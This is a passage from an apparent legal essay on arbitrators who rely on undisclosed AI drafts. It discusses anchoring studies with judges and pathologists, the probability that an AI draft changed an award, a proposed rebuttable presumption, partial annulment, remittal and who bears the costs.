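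An experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumor cells in images, found a smaller effect. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7 percent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tests for anchoring in the same kind of task by recording each expert's unaided estimate and checking whether it shifts toward the AI's figure. A losing party would want to know much the same about its arbitrator. A court can't rerun an arbitration without the draft, but a dated note of the arbitrator's view before using the tool would serve the same purpose as the unaided estimate.

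In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a computer-generated risk score in almost 1,900 bail cases. The score had little overall effect on the decisions, and an analysis published in 2025 found that it did not significantly improve their accuracy. But a trial like this may understate a tool's influence in daily use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations after seeing them in a larger share of cases.

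*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on generative AI, which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT with training tailored to it, another received AI access with generic training, and the third received only generic training. Judges with access and tailored training were more likely to adopt the tool. Higher adoption does not show that the tool changed decisions, because a judge can use it without deciding any case differently.

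None of these studies tested arbitrators writing real awards. Even from a perfect study of arbitrators, a party could learn little about one case. Suppose 60 of 100 arbitrators would dismiss the buyer's claim unaided, and 75 would dismiss it after reading a draft that recommends dismissal. If the draft led no arbitrator away from dismissal, it caused 15 of the 75 dismissals. A buyer who knows only that its arbitrator read the draft and dismissed the claim can then estimate a 20 percent chance that the draft changed the outcome.

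A 20 percent chance that the draft changed the outcome is more than fanciful, so it might help a party in Singapore if the court accepted this kind of complaint. It might just satisfy the "might well" test in England, but it falls far short of "would have". The chance exceeds 50 percent only if the draft more than doubles the share of arbitrators who reach the result it recommends. That is impossible if at least half would have reached it anyway, so statistics alone can never prove on the balance of probabilities that the draft changed the outcome when the AI recommended the more likely one.

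### For and against presuming an effect

A court could avoid the problem by presuming that the AI affected the result once a party has proved improper reliance. The best argument for this is that otherwise the party must prove something that nobody can know. Deliberations are secret, and even an honest arbitrator may not be able to tell whether an AI draft changed their mind. An arbitrator who kept the draft from the parties created this uncertainty, not the challenger. A presumption would also give arbitrators a reason to disclose their use of AI.

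The argument against presuming an effect is that most awards in this position may be sound. In the example above, a court that presumed an effect in all 75 dismissals would annul the 15 awards that the draft had changed, but also the 60 that it had not. As more arbitrators use AI, more losing parties would also look for traces of it, since finding one would help them as much as a good argument on the merits.

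A rebuttable presumption that the AI changed the outcome seems the better compromise, limited to cases where the AI supplied undisclosed material on an issue that decided the case. Refusing any presumption would leave the 15 losing parties without a remedy, however serious the arbitrator's conduct. The winner could rebut the presumption by producing a draft from before the AI session, or by showing that the result rests on another ground that the AI did not affect. The Swiss rule on unexplained omissions already puts a similar burden on the winner or the arbitrators. A party that proves delegation should not need the presumption, because delegation harms it whatever the result.

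Courts would have to be careful about the "other ground" when an AI system may have supplied it. In *4A_90/2025*, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court repeated that if an award rests on several independent grounds, the challenger must attack each of them. The tribunal had mentioned a second reason while saying that it was "not a basis for its decision", and the court still doubted whether the party could safely ignore it. An AI system can produce backup reasons in seconds. If an arbitrator asks for three alternative grounds and the system supplies them all, they should not count as independent.

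Public confidence is a poor guide to whether a person really decided, though Sheehan emphasized it in Quebec and some would base the case for a presumption on it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than human ones. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly in some other groups. Many people would apparently be satisfied if a human merely signed the algorithm's decision, which is what a party in a delegation case complains about.

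### What the party gets if it wins

A court need not annul the whole award. If the chatbot supplied only the electricity price, the court can annul the damages and leave the finding of liability in place, much as the Singapore courts annulled only the additional award of interest. If the chatbot decided which party won, the court will usually have to annul the entire award.

In April 2025 a Bavarian court annulled an award because the tribunal had denied a party its right to be heard and had given inadequate reasons, then sent the case back to the same tribunal (BayObLG, *Aufhebung eines inländischen Schiedsspruchs wegen Verletzung des Rechts auf rechtliches Gehörs*, 2025). Sending a case back is cheaper than starting again, but it doesn't always end the dispute. Mondaq's *Arbitration Newsletter Switzerland* describes a dispute over a casino project in the West Bank, in which the Swiss court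 partly annulled an award in 2017 because the tribunal had ignored a main argument that might have changed the result. The case went back to the arbitrators. According to Favre-Bulle (2020), in *Case Notes on International Arbitration*, the court annulled their new award in 2019 and held that a tribunal must follow the court's reasoning when a case is sent back to it.

Returning the case works best when the arbitrator missed something specific, such as the supplier's answer to the electricity price. The arbitrator can disclose the figure, invite comments and decide again. Returning the case works badly when the arbitrator adopted a machine's draft, because the arbitrator now has both the draft and a signed award to defend, and could write better reasons for the same result. A new arbitrator, as in Quebec, removes that problem but requires another hearing, and the buyer may lose again.

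People who did nothing wrong may have to pay the costs of a challenge. In *4A_90/2025*, a dispute over more than 700,000 dollars, the unsuccessful challenger had to pay 12,000 Swiss francs in court fees and 14,000 to its opponent. A successful challenge can be unfair to the other side. The Quebec health authority had no part in inventing the citations, but it lost its award and presumably has to pay the court costs because it opposed annulment.

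The arbitrator will often pay nothing. English law protects arbitrators from liability unless they acted in bad faith. Quebec's code also makes an exception for gross fault, and a party could argue that this covers an arbitrator who checked none of the authorities. To avoid relying on that argument, the parties could agree in the terms of appointment that the arbitrator must repay the fees if undisclosed AI use leads to annulment.
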